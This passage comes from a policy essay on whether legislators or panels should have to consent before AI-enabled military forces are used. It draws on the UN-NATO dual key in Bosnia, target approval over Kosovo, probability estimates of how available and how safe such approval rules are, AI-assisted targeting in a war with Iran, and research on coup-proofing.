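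General Rupert Smith, the British officer who by then commanded UN troops in Bosnia, had telephoned the governments with soldiers there to warn them about hostages, and they told him to go ahead. "Two bombings later, they were not ok," he recalled at the conference. President Clinton and the leaders of France and Britain conferred by telephone, and Clinton's advisers agreed to an indefinite pause in bombing. Nobody announced the pause, and the Dutch government, which had soldiers in Srebrenica, said it never heard about it. On 29 May General Bernard Janvier, who now commanded all UN forces in the former Yugoslavia, issued a directive that put the safety of UN personnel ahead of the mandate.

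### The requests from Srebrenica

The Serbs attacked Srebrenica early on 6 July 1995. A few hundred Dutch soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Thom Karremans were there to protect it. Karremans asked UN headquarters in Sarajevo about air support that day. Its chief of staff, General Kees Nicolai, did not pass a request on to Zagreb, because Janvier would use aircraft only as a last resort and only after the Dutch had fired their own weapons.

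Nicolai then told Karremans to create a situation that would meet Janvier's conditions. The Dutch set up "blocking positions" on the roads into the town, with white vehicles and blue helmets, so that the Serbs would have to attack them to get past. The conditions were meant to keep force a last resort, but they led officers to put their own soldiers in the line of fire.

The Serbs attacked a blocking position at about 18:30 on 10 July, according to the UN secretary-general's 1999 report on the fall of the town. The request reached Zagreb an hour later. Janvier consulted his staff, Akashi, NATO, the Dutch government and the Serbs themselves. By the time he finished, after 21:00, the fighting had died down, and he put off the decision. He asked NATO to have aircraft ready in the morning, for use only if the Serbs attacked with heavy weapons. Karremans nevertheless understood that massive air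 strikes were coming, and told the town's leaders to expect them.

NATO aircraft were in the air from 06:00 on 11 July. At 09:00, according to the BBC's *Timeline* of the siege, Karremans learned from Sarajevo that his request was on the wrong form. The corrected version reached Janvier at 10:30, but the Serbs had not yet attacked that morning, so the request did not meet the condition he had set the night before. At about 11:00 the aircraft ran low on fuel and left for Italy, and the Serbs began their final assault soon afterwards.

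The UN approved close air support at 12:17. At about 14:40 two Dutch F-16s bombed Serb positions near the town. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and shell the refugees unless the attacks stopped. Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister, telephoned NATO's air operations centre in Italy and told an officer there to stop the attacks. No agreement gave the Netherlands a veto over the strikes, but the Dutch air controller on the ground obeyed his government and sent the next aircraft away.

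Srebrenica fell that afternoon. Over the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys, a massacre that an international tribunal later ruled was genocide.

### How much the two keys were to blame

The former officials who met in The Hague agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. Brian Gawne made this criticism more strongly in a 1996 paper for the US Naval War College, subtitled "Paralyzed by Design".

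The US Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the delay at nearly 18 hours, from the attack on the evening of 10 July to the approval the next day. But much of that delay was a refusal, or something close to one, because Janvier had the request by 19:30 and could have approved it that evening. The three hours lost on the morning of 11 July are better evidence for the unity of command objection. While a wrong form and a chain of distant headquarters held up approval, the aircraft used up the time they could stay overhead, which delayed the attack further.

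Even those hours passed within the UN's own chain of command. NATO had its aircraft ready, was waiting for a request, and did not delay its answer. If Janvier had commanded the aircraft as well as the troops, under the same instructions from the same governments, he would probably have hesitated just as long. Giving NATO sole authority might not have produced an earlier attack either. On 9 July, when American officials pressed within NATO for air strikes, the Dutch opposed them as too dangerous.

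The 1999 report criticized the UN itself. It found that even the narrowest reading of the mandate justified close air support days before the town fell, since Serb tanks were already firing at Dutch observation posts. UN officials had held back because they feared for the hostages, did not want the UN to become a party to the war, and doubted that they could stop NATO once they had given the UN's approval.

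Changing the keys would not have removed the causes of those fears. UN planners had estimated that protecting the safe areas would take 34,000 more troops. The Security Council approved 7,600, who were slow to arrive, and relied on the threat of air power to make up for the shortfall. But there were too few peacekeepers to defend the towns, and those who were there could be taken hostage. Their mandate was also so badly drafted that Akashi said people read it up to a hundred times without making sense of it. Voorhoeve thought the text perfectly clear and pointed out that NATO later bombed the Serbs on the basis of the same resolution.

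It is also not certain that prompt air support would have saved Srebrenica. The attackers were a few thousand men with well-hidden guns, and because of Serb missiles, NATO could keep aircraft over the town only for limited periods. General Michael Ryan, who ran NATO's air operations, insisted that nobody could defend a safe area from the air without competent troops on the ground. However, captured documents show that the Serbs at first planned only to shrink the enclave. They decided to take the town on 9 July, after meeting little resistance. An air attack before then might have changed their minds, but the request made in those days never reached anyone who held a key to authorize strikes.

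On this evidence, the dual key delayed strikes at Srebrenica by some hours on its last morning, but the soldiers' exposure and the governments' unwillingness to strike did more harm. An objector can fairly answer that the dual key is hard to separate from that unwillingness, because a second key lets one unwilling party stop everybody. Any veto has this effect, including the one the nine legislators hold in the depot example, and better paperwork would not remove it.

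### The new arrangement after London

On 21 July governments met in London and warned the Serbs not to attack Goražde. Before the conference the British prime minister, John Major, told Smith that the next attack there would bring continuous bombing and that Smith would have the UN's key. On 26 July Boutros-Ghali gave the key to his military commanders and took himself and Akashi out of the decision. France had more soldiers in Bosnia than any other country and wanted a part in the decision, so Janvier received the key for air strikes.

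Janvier and NATO's Admiral Leighton Smith signed the detailed terms on 10 August. The two sides had widened the areas that NATO could bomb, so an attack on one safe area might bring strikes across half the country. NATO's planners had prepared their targets in advance. Once bombing began, it would continue until both commanders agreed that the reason for it no longer existed. Under the old rules, either key holder could prevent an attack by doing nothing, but under the new terms a campaign that had already begun would continue if one of them did nothing.

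On 28 August a shell killed 37 people at the Sarajevo market, according to Owen's *The Balkans Air Campaign Study*. Janvier was away, so Rupert Smith held the UN's key, and he used it to authorize the strikes on 29 August. The bombing started early on 30 August and lasted about two weeks, with a break of a few days for talks. The Serbs withdrew their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo, and in November the warring parties agreed to peace at Dayton, Ohio.

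Supporters of a second consent can point out that this successful campaign still needed two keys. The reform moved the UN's key from a diplomat to a general and attached it to a plan. But other conditions had also changed by then. The British were taking their soldiers out of Goražde, which left the Serbs fewer hostages to seize. France and Britain had sent a rapid reaction force with artillery. A Croatian offensive had beaten Serb forces farther west, and the United States had taken charge of the diplomacy. The campaign shows that a dual key need not prevent effective bombing, but nobody can tell from it how much the reform contributed.

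It also shows that the length of a delay matters less than what happens during it. About a day and a half passed between the shell hitting the market and the first bombs, twice as long as the delay at Srebrenica. Smith used the time to establish who had fired the shell and to get the last British troops out of Serb reach. NATO was trying to coerce an army that would still be there when the bombing began, whereas the help at Srebrenica was for people who were about to be overrun.

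### Approving targets over Kosovo

In 1999 NATO went to war with Yugoslavia over its treatment of the Albanian majority in Kosovo, a Serbian province. The UN no longer held a key to air strikes, as it had in Bosnia, but NATO's nineteen members still had to agree among themselves. In January the North Atlantic Council authorized NATO's secretary-general, Javier Solana, to order air strikes if diplomacy failed, and in March he did. Because the allies had consented nearly two months earlier, they did not have to debate the war again when the strikes began.

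The allies were much less willing to give up control of the targets. General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, needed their agreement to move to a wider class of targets. Washington, London and Paris also reviewed sensitive individual targets, particularly in Belgrade, and President Clinton looked at some himself. Any ally could keep its own aircraft or bases out of an attack it disliked. The Council never formally approved the last phase of the air plan, but the allies let Solana and Clark attack many of its targets under a generous reading of the previous phase.

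Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, told the Senate that October he would have struck Belgrade's leaders, electricity and bridges on the first night. He thought that adding targets gradually had taught the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, that he could endure the bombing. Clark, too, resented having to seek approval from allied capitals and sometimes losing a target at the last minute. But he made holding the alliance together one of his main aims, because he could not have fought the war without it.

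Congress's auditors at GAO heard similar complaints. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) found that the need to keep the allies together had led to departures from American military doctrine that troubled many US commanders and planners. Yet the same report lists what NATO achieved: Yugoslav forces left Kosovo, the refugees went home, and no allied soldier died in combat. Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, credited the victory to NATO's cohesion (Cohen and Shelton 2000), though both had an interest in praising the alliance.

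The war took 78 days, and no one can know how long it would have taken under Short's approach. A heavy first night might have made Milošević give in, or it might have split the allies and ended the campaign. Some of the worst constraints had nothing to do with shared consent. On the first day, Clinton ruled out a ground invasion. Officials in several capitals also expected Milošević to yield within days, so the commanders started with only enough approved targets for a few nights.

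Some refusals probably spared civilians. President Jacques Chirac said afterwards that Belgrade still had bridges because France had objected to bombing them. But review by distant officials was poor protection against error, because a second approver who sees only what the first one saw will tend to approve the same errors. In May an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had proposed the target because it believed the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency, and the officials who checked it relied on databases with the same mistake.

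Clark and Short also disagreed with each other. Clark wanted to bomb the Yugoslav army in Kosovo, and Short thought this wasted aircraft that could be attacking Belgrade. Unity of command settled the argument quickly, because Clark was the senior officer. But it may have favoured the weaker plan, since investigators later found far fewer destroyed tanks in Kosovo than NATO had claimed during the war.

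### Pristina airfield

The bombing stopped on 10 June 1999. NATO troops under a British lieutenant general, Michael Jackson, were about to enter Kosovo when some 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and occupied the airfield at Pristina, the capital. Russia had opposed the war and wanted part of Kosovo for its own peacekeepers. Clark feared that Russia would fly in thousands more soldiers and in effect partition the province. On 13 June he ordered Jackson to block the runways.

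Jackson refused and told Clark that he was not going to start the Third World War for him. Both men called their superiors. General Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces, supported Jackson, and Clark found that Washington would not insist, so the runways stayed open. Jackson's soldiers shared food and water with the Russians, who had arrived without enough of either, and within a week the American and Russian governments had agreed on a place for Russian troops in the NATO-led force.

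Clark formally headed a single chain of command, but Britain, like every ally, had kept the right to withhold its soldiers from an order, the same right that Haig used against Foch in 1918. Clark could not replace Jackson without the consent of the British government, which agreed with Jackson. Both sides knew whom to call, and Jackson's refusal had the backing of a second authority, his own government.

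Clark has defended his order. He thought the Russians would not fight over parked vehicles, and he may have been right. Jackson's refusal also did little harm partly because Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria would not let Russian transport planes cross their airspace. If the planes had arrived, historians might now blame him for losing half of Kosovo. But with 200 Russians facing a much larger NATO force, and tired soldiers on both sides, testing whether the Russians would fight was a bad idea. Jackson's refusal gave the governments time to negotiate, whereas robots under Clark's sole control would have blocked the runways.

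### What made consent costly

Bosnia and Kosovo suggest four things to look for in a proposal. The first is whether the approver must consent to each strike. The allies readily agreed to start the Kosovo war, then spent weeks arguing over which buildings to hit. In Bosnia, the UN stopped judging each request separately and agreed on zones and conditions for strikes, which let its generals act within hours. The nine legislators would be in the same position as the Council in January 1999, and the parliamentary commissioner would be in the same position as the allied capitals that April.

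Distance made approvals less informed as well as slower. On the evening of 10 July 1995, while Janvier was considering the request from Srebrenica, an aide to Boutros-Ghali incorrectly told the Security Council that the Dutch had not asked for air support and that the Serbs had stopped advancing. Legislators could be just as badly informed about a border a few hundred kilometres away. They would need a direct report from the force, and preferably a source that the general does not control.

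Nobody had to answer the Dutch requests for air support at Srebrenica by a particular time. Janvier could consult one more person, and headquarters could send back a form, without anyone formally refusing. NATO's ten-day ultimatum to the Serbs in February 1994 also set a deadline for the key holders, because everyone knew when they would have to decide. A rule could give the nine legislators two hours to vote and require them to record any refusal explicitly.

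A deadline is of little use unless the rule also says what happens when it passes. In the old Bosnian system, silence meant no attack, and no one had chosen that outcome for a town about to fall. NATO's councils often use the opposite rule, under which a proposal takes effect unless a member objects by a set hour. Neither default suits every use of an AI force. Releasing the robots when the legislators stay silent may make sense for an invasion at the border, but not for an operation that includes the capital.

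## Estimating the cost in speed and readiness

Officers who complain that a second consent would make forces slow and unready seldom quantify the effect. A drafter can estimate how long it takes to reach the approvers, how long they take to decide, how often no decision comes, and how much training a force loses if it cannot exercise without consent. Because there is little experience with AI forces, the estimates have to start from assumed figures, but even rough ones show which rules would greatly slow forces or reduce their readiness.

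### How long an answer takes

An approval delays the force only if it takes longer than the preparations the force has to make anyway. Suppose the general's staff in the depot example need three hours to charge the robots, load maps and move the first of them out. If they ask the legislators at the start, an answer within two hours causes no delay, while one that takes five hours delays the force by two. The law should therefore let the general prepare the robots, still locked, while the legislators deliberate.

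A two-hour deadline can still be too long. A column of tanks moving at thirty kilometres an hour crosses a fifty-kilometre border zone in an hour and forty minutes, so the legislators could meet the deadline and still release the robots after the tanks had crossed it. The legislators can vote before anyone crosses if the neighbour has been massing troops for a week, but only consent given in advance would help against an attack without warning.

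The wait also depends on how many approvers must answer. If three people must all agree, the general waits for the slowest, but under a two-of-three rule the wait ends once the two fastest have approved.

### The chance that no answer comes

Suppose the general's staff can reach each approver in time with probability 0.95, and that whether they reach one has no bearing on whether they reach another. A rule with one approver then works 95 percent of the time. If three approvers must all answer, the figure is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7 percent. If any two of the three suffice, the rule also works when exactly one is missing:

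0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

A two-of-three panel is therefore available about 99.3 percent of the time, more often than a single person. Each additional approver makes a decision harder to get only if each one has a veto, though opponents of shared authorization tend to assume this is always the case. The depot committee would have enough members available just 63 percent of the time if all nine had to answer, but almost always if five were enough.

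This advantage disappears when the deadline is very short. If each approver is reachable with probability *p*, at least two of three are reachable with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is higher than *p* only when *p* is above one half. With five minutes to answer, *p* might be 0.4, and the panel would then have two reachable approvers about 35 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single approver.

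Treating the approvers as independent is also unrealistic, because a jammed network or a bombed telephone exchange can cut off all of them at once. If that happens 4 percent of the time, the figures fall to about 91.2 percent for one approver, 82.3 percent for all three and 95.3 percent for two of three. Most of the two-of-three panel's remaining failures come from the network, so a separate radio link would help more than a fourth approver. Four percent may be far too low during an invasion, since the invader has every reason to attack communications first. The US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, according to a War on the Rocks article that defends autonomous weapons partly on that ground.

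The head of government must also be reachable. If that is possible 95 percent of the time and two of the three panel members must also agree, both the head of government and a panel majority are available about 94.3 percent of the time. The panel therefore lowers availability by less than one percentage point, or by about four and a half points if its communications can fail as a whole. If each of the three approvers had a veto, availability would fall to 81.5 percent even with a perfect network.

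An approver who can be reached may still refuse a justified request. If each approver is reachable 95 percent of the time and wrongly refuses a tenth of justified requests, a two-of-three panel approves such requests about 94 percent of the time, but a panel that requires all three to agree approves them only 62.5 percent of the time. Much of the delay at Srebrenica came from reluctance, so wrongful refusals may be more common than missed calls.

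### The chance of a wrong yes

The same arithmetic gives the protection against wrongful orders that a country gets in return. Suppose the head of government wants to send the robots into the capital, and each approver has a 10 percent chance of wrongly consenting. The order goes through 10 percent of the time with a single approver, 2.8 percent if two of three must agree, and 0.1 percent if all three must agree.

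These figures are far too optimistic if one leader appointed all the approvers. A leader who wants compliance will look for it in every appointee, so if one would approve an illegal order, the others probably would too. They may also all owe their careers to the same person, fear dismissal and read the same misleading briefing.

Suppose instead that there is a 5 percent chance that the leader has filled all three seats with loyalists who will approve anything. Otherwise each approver errs independently, slightly more than 5 percent of the time, so each one's overall chance of wrongful consent is still 10 percent. Three approvers who must all agree would then let the illegal order through about 5 percent of the time, fifty times as often as if their errors were fully independent.

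| Rule | Reachable in time | Reachable, with a 4% shared failure | Wrongful consent, independent approvers | Wrongful consent, with a 5% chance of a packed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 95% | 91.2% | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 85.7% | 82.3% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 95.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

Requiring all three approvers to agree greatly reduces availability. It also greatly improves safety if the approvers are independent, but adds almost no safety if the panel may be packed. In that case, a country would do better to change who appoints the approvers.

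Under the more favourable assumptions, adding a two-of-three panel stops about 97% of illegal orders and blocks fewer than 1% of lawful ones. Whether the panel is worth adding depends on how likely the country is to face a surprise attack or an illegal order, and how bad each would be. A country with a hostile army on its border and a long record of lawful government might reasonably reject it. But an opponent who rejects it should say which of the numbers is wrong.

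### Exercises and drills

A force that needs consent each time it trains will train less. If it needs forty days of exercises a year and gets no answer for one day in ten, it loses four days. The general would also have trouble planning exercises with other units, because their schedules would depend on the vote.

A law can avoid this loss by carefully defining what needs consent. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs American autonomous weapons. It requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before "fielding", which it defines as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A similar definition would let the general train the robots without asking the legislators.

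However, someone planning a coup could call its first stage an exercise. The law could confine training to named ranges, keep live ammunition there and require notice to the committee before large numbers of robots move. These conditions would be a nuisance to commanders but take away few training days.

The approvers need practice as well. Unannounced drills would show how quickly they answer and replace the assumed 95 percent with a measured figure. If the country runs sixty drills, a little more than one a week for a year, and the panel answers in time in all of them, the country can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 5 percent. The panel would do worse if an enemy jammed the network than in an ordinary drill, so some drills should cut off the usual communication lines.

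AI can erode soldiers' training even when nobody needs a second person's consent. Liang reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects soldiers' retention of essential skills. Any skill loss caused by using AI should not be attributed to the requirement for a second approver.

### Approving each strike and approving a campaign

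Requiring consent slows operations much more when approvers have to consider individual strikes. The war with Iran gives some idea of the pace of strikes. In the first 24 hours, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Maven, built by the company Palantir, gathers data from drones, satellites and other sensors on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or missile could hit them. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before the system existed.

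If a panel spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the review would take about 83 hours. To finish in a day, the country would need four panels working around the clock, or eleven if each worked an eight-hour shift. Eleven panels of three members would require 33 officials working only on this review, each with the clearance and knowledge to judge a target.

After three weeks the pace slowed to between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Al-Monitor (2026) reported, which would still keep two panels busy around the clock. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. A single panel working nonstop would have needed 45 days to review them all.

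Authorizing the campaign once would avoid this delay, because the officers choosing targets would never wait for the legislators. The pace of strikes is therefore an argument against the parliamentary commissioner but not against the three-judge panel.

A panel could review some targets ahead of time. The United States chose the day the war began, and a panel working six hours a day could have reviewed 1,000 fixed targets in two weeks. Early review would remove most of the delay, but the panel would still share operational command.

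Five minutes is also too little for a serious check, and the officers who use these systems may get even less. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who said that the time for reviewing intelligence on each target was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. One of the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. A second official clicking through the same queue would probably cause delay without adding much judgment.

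The savings in staff are another reason to want an earlier check. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work. A team of twenty lacks most of those people. A vote on the campaign brings someone outside that team into the decision to begin, though it does not replace the missing staff's knowledge of targets.

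How much a country gains from striking so fast is also uncertain. Feldstein thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July the admiral in charge of the campaign had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. Speed clearly helped with some tasks. Brennan cites an Air Force general who said AI had cut the time it took to get a threat warning to a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. But warning a pilot is not a use of force, and no sensible rule would require consent for it.

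### Missions that cannot wait

Some uses of force leave no time to get anyone's consent. If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile 30 kilometres away, and the missile travels at 300 metres a second, it arrives in 100 seconds. In 2021 Gen. Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, asked whether a person could make a hundred separate decisions to fire at a drone swarm that had jammed the sensors and appeared at the last moment. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense, he said that commanders used to discuss a strike around a map with their lawyer, but in future would not have "30 seconds to stand around a mapboard".

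Shooting down missiles, defending ships and firing at incoming drones clearly belong in this group, and armed forces already automate parts of these missions. The Army's C-RAM gun, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, and the Patriot missile system can fire automatically at targets that meet set criteria.

Pre-authorization lets these missions proceed without delay. The legislators could agree once a year that named bases, ships and cities may use automatic defences against missiles, shells and drones.

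Inside the Pentagon, Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons unanimously before formal development, and three to do so again before fielding. The officials review each type of weapon, not each use of it. The directive exempts weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if an operator supervises the weapons and they fire only at objects. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

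Murray said that a human had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and he believed that existing policy required this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was mistaken, because the directive contains no such requirement. A legislature that wants automatic defences to fire only at machines should therefore write that limit into its consent rather than assume the armed forces already have such a rule.

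In 2003, Patriot batteries in automatic mode mistakenly shot down American and British aircraft, killing three aircrew. No committee could have intervened in the seconds before those launches, but a committee that had to renew its consent every year could have asked when crews were allowed to switch on the automatic mode.

### How pre-authorization can empty the rule

Critics of pre-authorization can reply that a government will widen any exception until the rule covers nothing. The Department of Defense has already widened one in Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version exempted from review weapons that defended manned bases and vehicles, and the 2023 version added weapons that defend drones and other unmanned vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone analyst, told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, since a weapon that protects the robot carrying it may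 now be exempt.

Suppose the legislators in the depot example adopted the broader exemption and forgot to limit it to objects. The head of government could then send robots that look unarmed to patrol a square in the capital, wait for a protester to throw a stone, and let the robots defend themselves, all without asking the committee.

Counter-drone fire is the hardest exemption to limit, because governments want it at home as well as at the front. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo responds to a real problem, a surge of unauthorized drones over American bases. But officials who have to report every refusal and no approvals will learn to approve requests.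 A fairer record would also list the risks of acting.

Drafters can judge an exemption by asking whether the forces it covers could take or hold a capital. Interceptors fixed around a naval base could not arrest a parliament, but they could shoot down aircraft bringing loyal troops to rescue it. If the loyal forces were mostly drones, a plotter who controlled the counter-drone guns would have a great advantage. The exemption should therefore tie each system to the place it protects, ensure that an operator can stop it, and expire unless the approvers renew it.

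The description of the target matters as much as the place. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) contrasts permission to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks with permission to attack "any armored vehicle". The second would cover a loyal general's tanks as well as an invader's. But permission can also be too narrow. In the article's example, a swarm sets off to attack a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier and finds that the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. For an invasion, the legislators could allow attacks on all armoured vehicles but only inside the border zone, where the general needs the latitude and a plotter would gain little from it.

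Limits of this kind also suit the way the machines work. Annett and Giordano, who proposed the layers of human oversight, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that a person who approves only the final strike acts too late, because software has by then positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Approving every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose that commanders build their intent and limits into the software beforehand. A legislature's border zone could be built in at the same time.

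### Rivals without such rules

Supporters of rapid deployment also argue that other countries will not bind themselves and so will act faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, states that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Russia is the usual example. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, according to Just Security's account of Ukrainian intelligence.

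The speed argument is strong against requiring approval for each strike. If a Russian V2U drone picks its target in a second and a defending drone has to wait five minutes for a panel, the defender loses. But a force that already has approval for a campaign can pick its targets just as fast as the V2U. The speed of drones in combat is therefore little reason to limit how long a government may take to decide whether to send them.

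A rival gains some advantage by choosing when to attack. It could strike on a holiday, when the legislators are scattered, and jam their telephones in the first minute. Advance consent for the border zone removes most of that advantage, and a threshold rule with deputies for absent members reduces the rest. Shared authorization still hinders operations that nobody foresaw and that cannot wait a few hours, such as a sudden chance to destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground outside the zone. Its supporters should admit that a country that adopts it will occasionally miss such a chance.

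Rivals' freedom from rules is also a poor guide to how much freedom a country should give its own leader. The argument that a country must keep up with faster rivals would justify removing any check that takes time, including a president's power to approve a war before the generals begin it. Few of the officers who make this argument would remove that power, so they too accept some delay for the sake of control.

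## Weighing evidence that guarding against coups weakens armies

A guard against coups could weaken a force in ways that estimates of delay do not capture. If leaders organise an army mainly so that it cannot overthrow them, it may fight badly even when its orders arrive on time. Shared authorization of AI forces is partly a guard against coups, so an opponent can argue that it will have the same effect. Political scientists have studied coup-proofing for decades, mostly in dictatorships, and their research is the closest thing to systematic evidence on this question.

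### How rulers guard against coups

Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Iraq and Syria were among the most coup-prone countries in the world, yet by 1999 Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq for twenty years and Hafez al-Asad had ruled Syria for nearly thirty. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) explains how both men and the Saudi royal family stayed in power. These rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and to members of trusted tribes or sects, built a second army to balance the regular one, and set several security agencies to watch the officers and each other.

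Iraq's rulers learned some of this in June 1973, when the ruling party's security chief, Nazim Kzar, almost carried out a coup. It helped him that he ran the regime's only security service. The regime then created more security agencies, one of which eventually had 5,000 members, enough to put agents in every unit of the army. The parallel army was the Republican Guard, which had only one brigade when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Saddam sent that brigade to the front but returned part of it to protect the capital. After the 1991 Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard, which protected him from the ordinary Republican Guard as well as from the army.

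Rulers can also interfere with the regular army directly, as the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016). They rotate officers between posts so that no commander wins the troops' loyalty. They ban live-fire exercises or limit how many units may train together, especially near the capital. They make field commanders refer small decisions to headquarters and discourage officers from talking to one another.

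South Vietnam did nearly all of this while fighting for its survival. President Ngo Dinh Diem sent orders from his palace to corps and division commanders, bypassing the general staff. He kept the paratroopers, marines and rangers under separate chains of command so he could use one against another. A later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, kept able officers out of senior posts because he feared they would overthrow him, according to one of his former generals. In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of the army's combat battalions did no training, and only 4 percent trained for a month or more.

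Quinlivan thought skilled officers could make a ruler safer from coups, because trained officers would see how much force a coup needs and make detailed plans that security agencies could discover. Talmadge disagrees, arguing that rulers who fear coups usually prefer unskilled officers. If Quinlivan is right, a country can guard against coups while weakening its army less than South Vietnam did.

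### Effects on fighting power

Quinlivan says parallel units often fight well because they get better weapons and keep their soldiers longer. Problems appear when they have to work with the rest of the military. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to its guard units and to two divisions held in reserve, so the troops who made the surprise first assault had older tanks. Iraq's army chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

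Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing harms leadership, initiative and coordination between units, so a country fights worse the more it coup-proofs relative to its opponent. They tested this against data on battlefield outcomes from many wars.

Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, built a new data set on who wins wars and found that regimes that coup-proof had a "substantially lower probability" of winning, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. The controls matter because poor countries tend to have both more coups and weaker armies. Narang and Talmadge also criticize earlier research for often treating the absence of recent coups as a sign of healthy relations between soldiers and politicians, a measure on which the United States and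 Iraq were alike when they fought in 1991.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, compared dictatorships before and after failed coups with dictatorships that had none, and found that rulers divide their forces moderately more after surviving an attempt. An army that has just tried to overthrow its ruler is probably already full of suspicion, and may have lost many officers to a purge. Some of the weakness that researchers attribute to divided forces may therefore come from the failed coup.

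Comparing units within one army avoids much of this difficulty, because the units share a government, a culture and an economy. In her doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), Talmadge paired North Vietnam with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, opponents roughly matched in ways that usually affect fighting power. She studied major ground battles in which outside powers played little part, and judged whether units held together, used basic tactics well and could carry out complex operations.

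South Vietnam's 1st Division was the exception in a weak army. Talmadge found that it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. The division was stationed near the northern border, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup, and it faced heavy attacks. Its commander, Ngo Quang Truong, chose battalion commanders for their skill and trained his men regularly.

Iraq offers a before-and-after comparison. In 1986, after years of stalemate with Iran, Saddam began promoting Republican Guard officers on merit, training the units seriously and letting their commanders make more decisions. He left the rest of the army largely unchanged. The Guard grew from seven brigades to twenty-eight and led the offensives that ended the war in 1988. After the war Saddam returned to his earlier practices, and by 1991 Iraqi forces were ineffective again (Talmadge 2013, *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*).

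These comparisons are the best evidence that coup-proofing itself does harm, but the better units had other advantages. The Republican Guard took competent officers and soldiers from the regular army and drafted college students. Iraq also used chemical weapons heavily in 1988 against an exhausted enemy. Talmadge studied only four countries and deliberately left out democracies.

Her main conclusion weakens the unity of command objection. Saddam did not give his generals much more independence in 1986, and North Vietnam's Communist Party controlled its army at least as closely as Diem controlled his. Both forces fought well because of how their leaders intervened. An army can therefore fight well under political control, provided that the control does not interfere with training, promotion on merit or communication.

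### Whether counterweights stop coups

In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), political scientist Erica De Bruin studied counterbalancing, the practice of setting other armed forces against the regular military. She combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. The difficulty of coordinating several forces mattered less.

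Counterbalancing can also provoke coup attempts. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, attributes this to resentment in the regular army, whose officers may see a new guard force as a threat to their position. The evidence is mixed, though, as *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, a global study of 1961 to 2000, found that counterbalancing deters coup activity.

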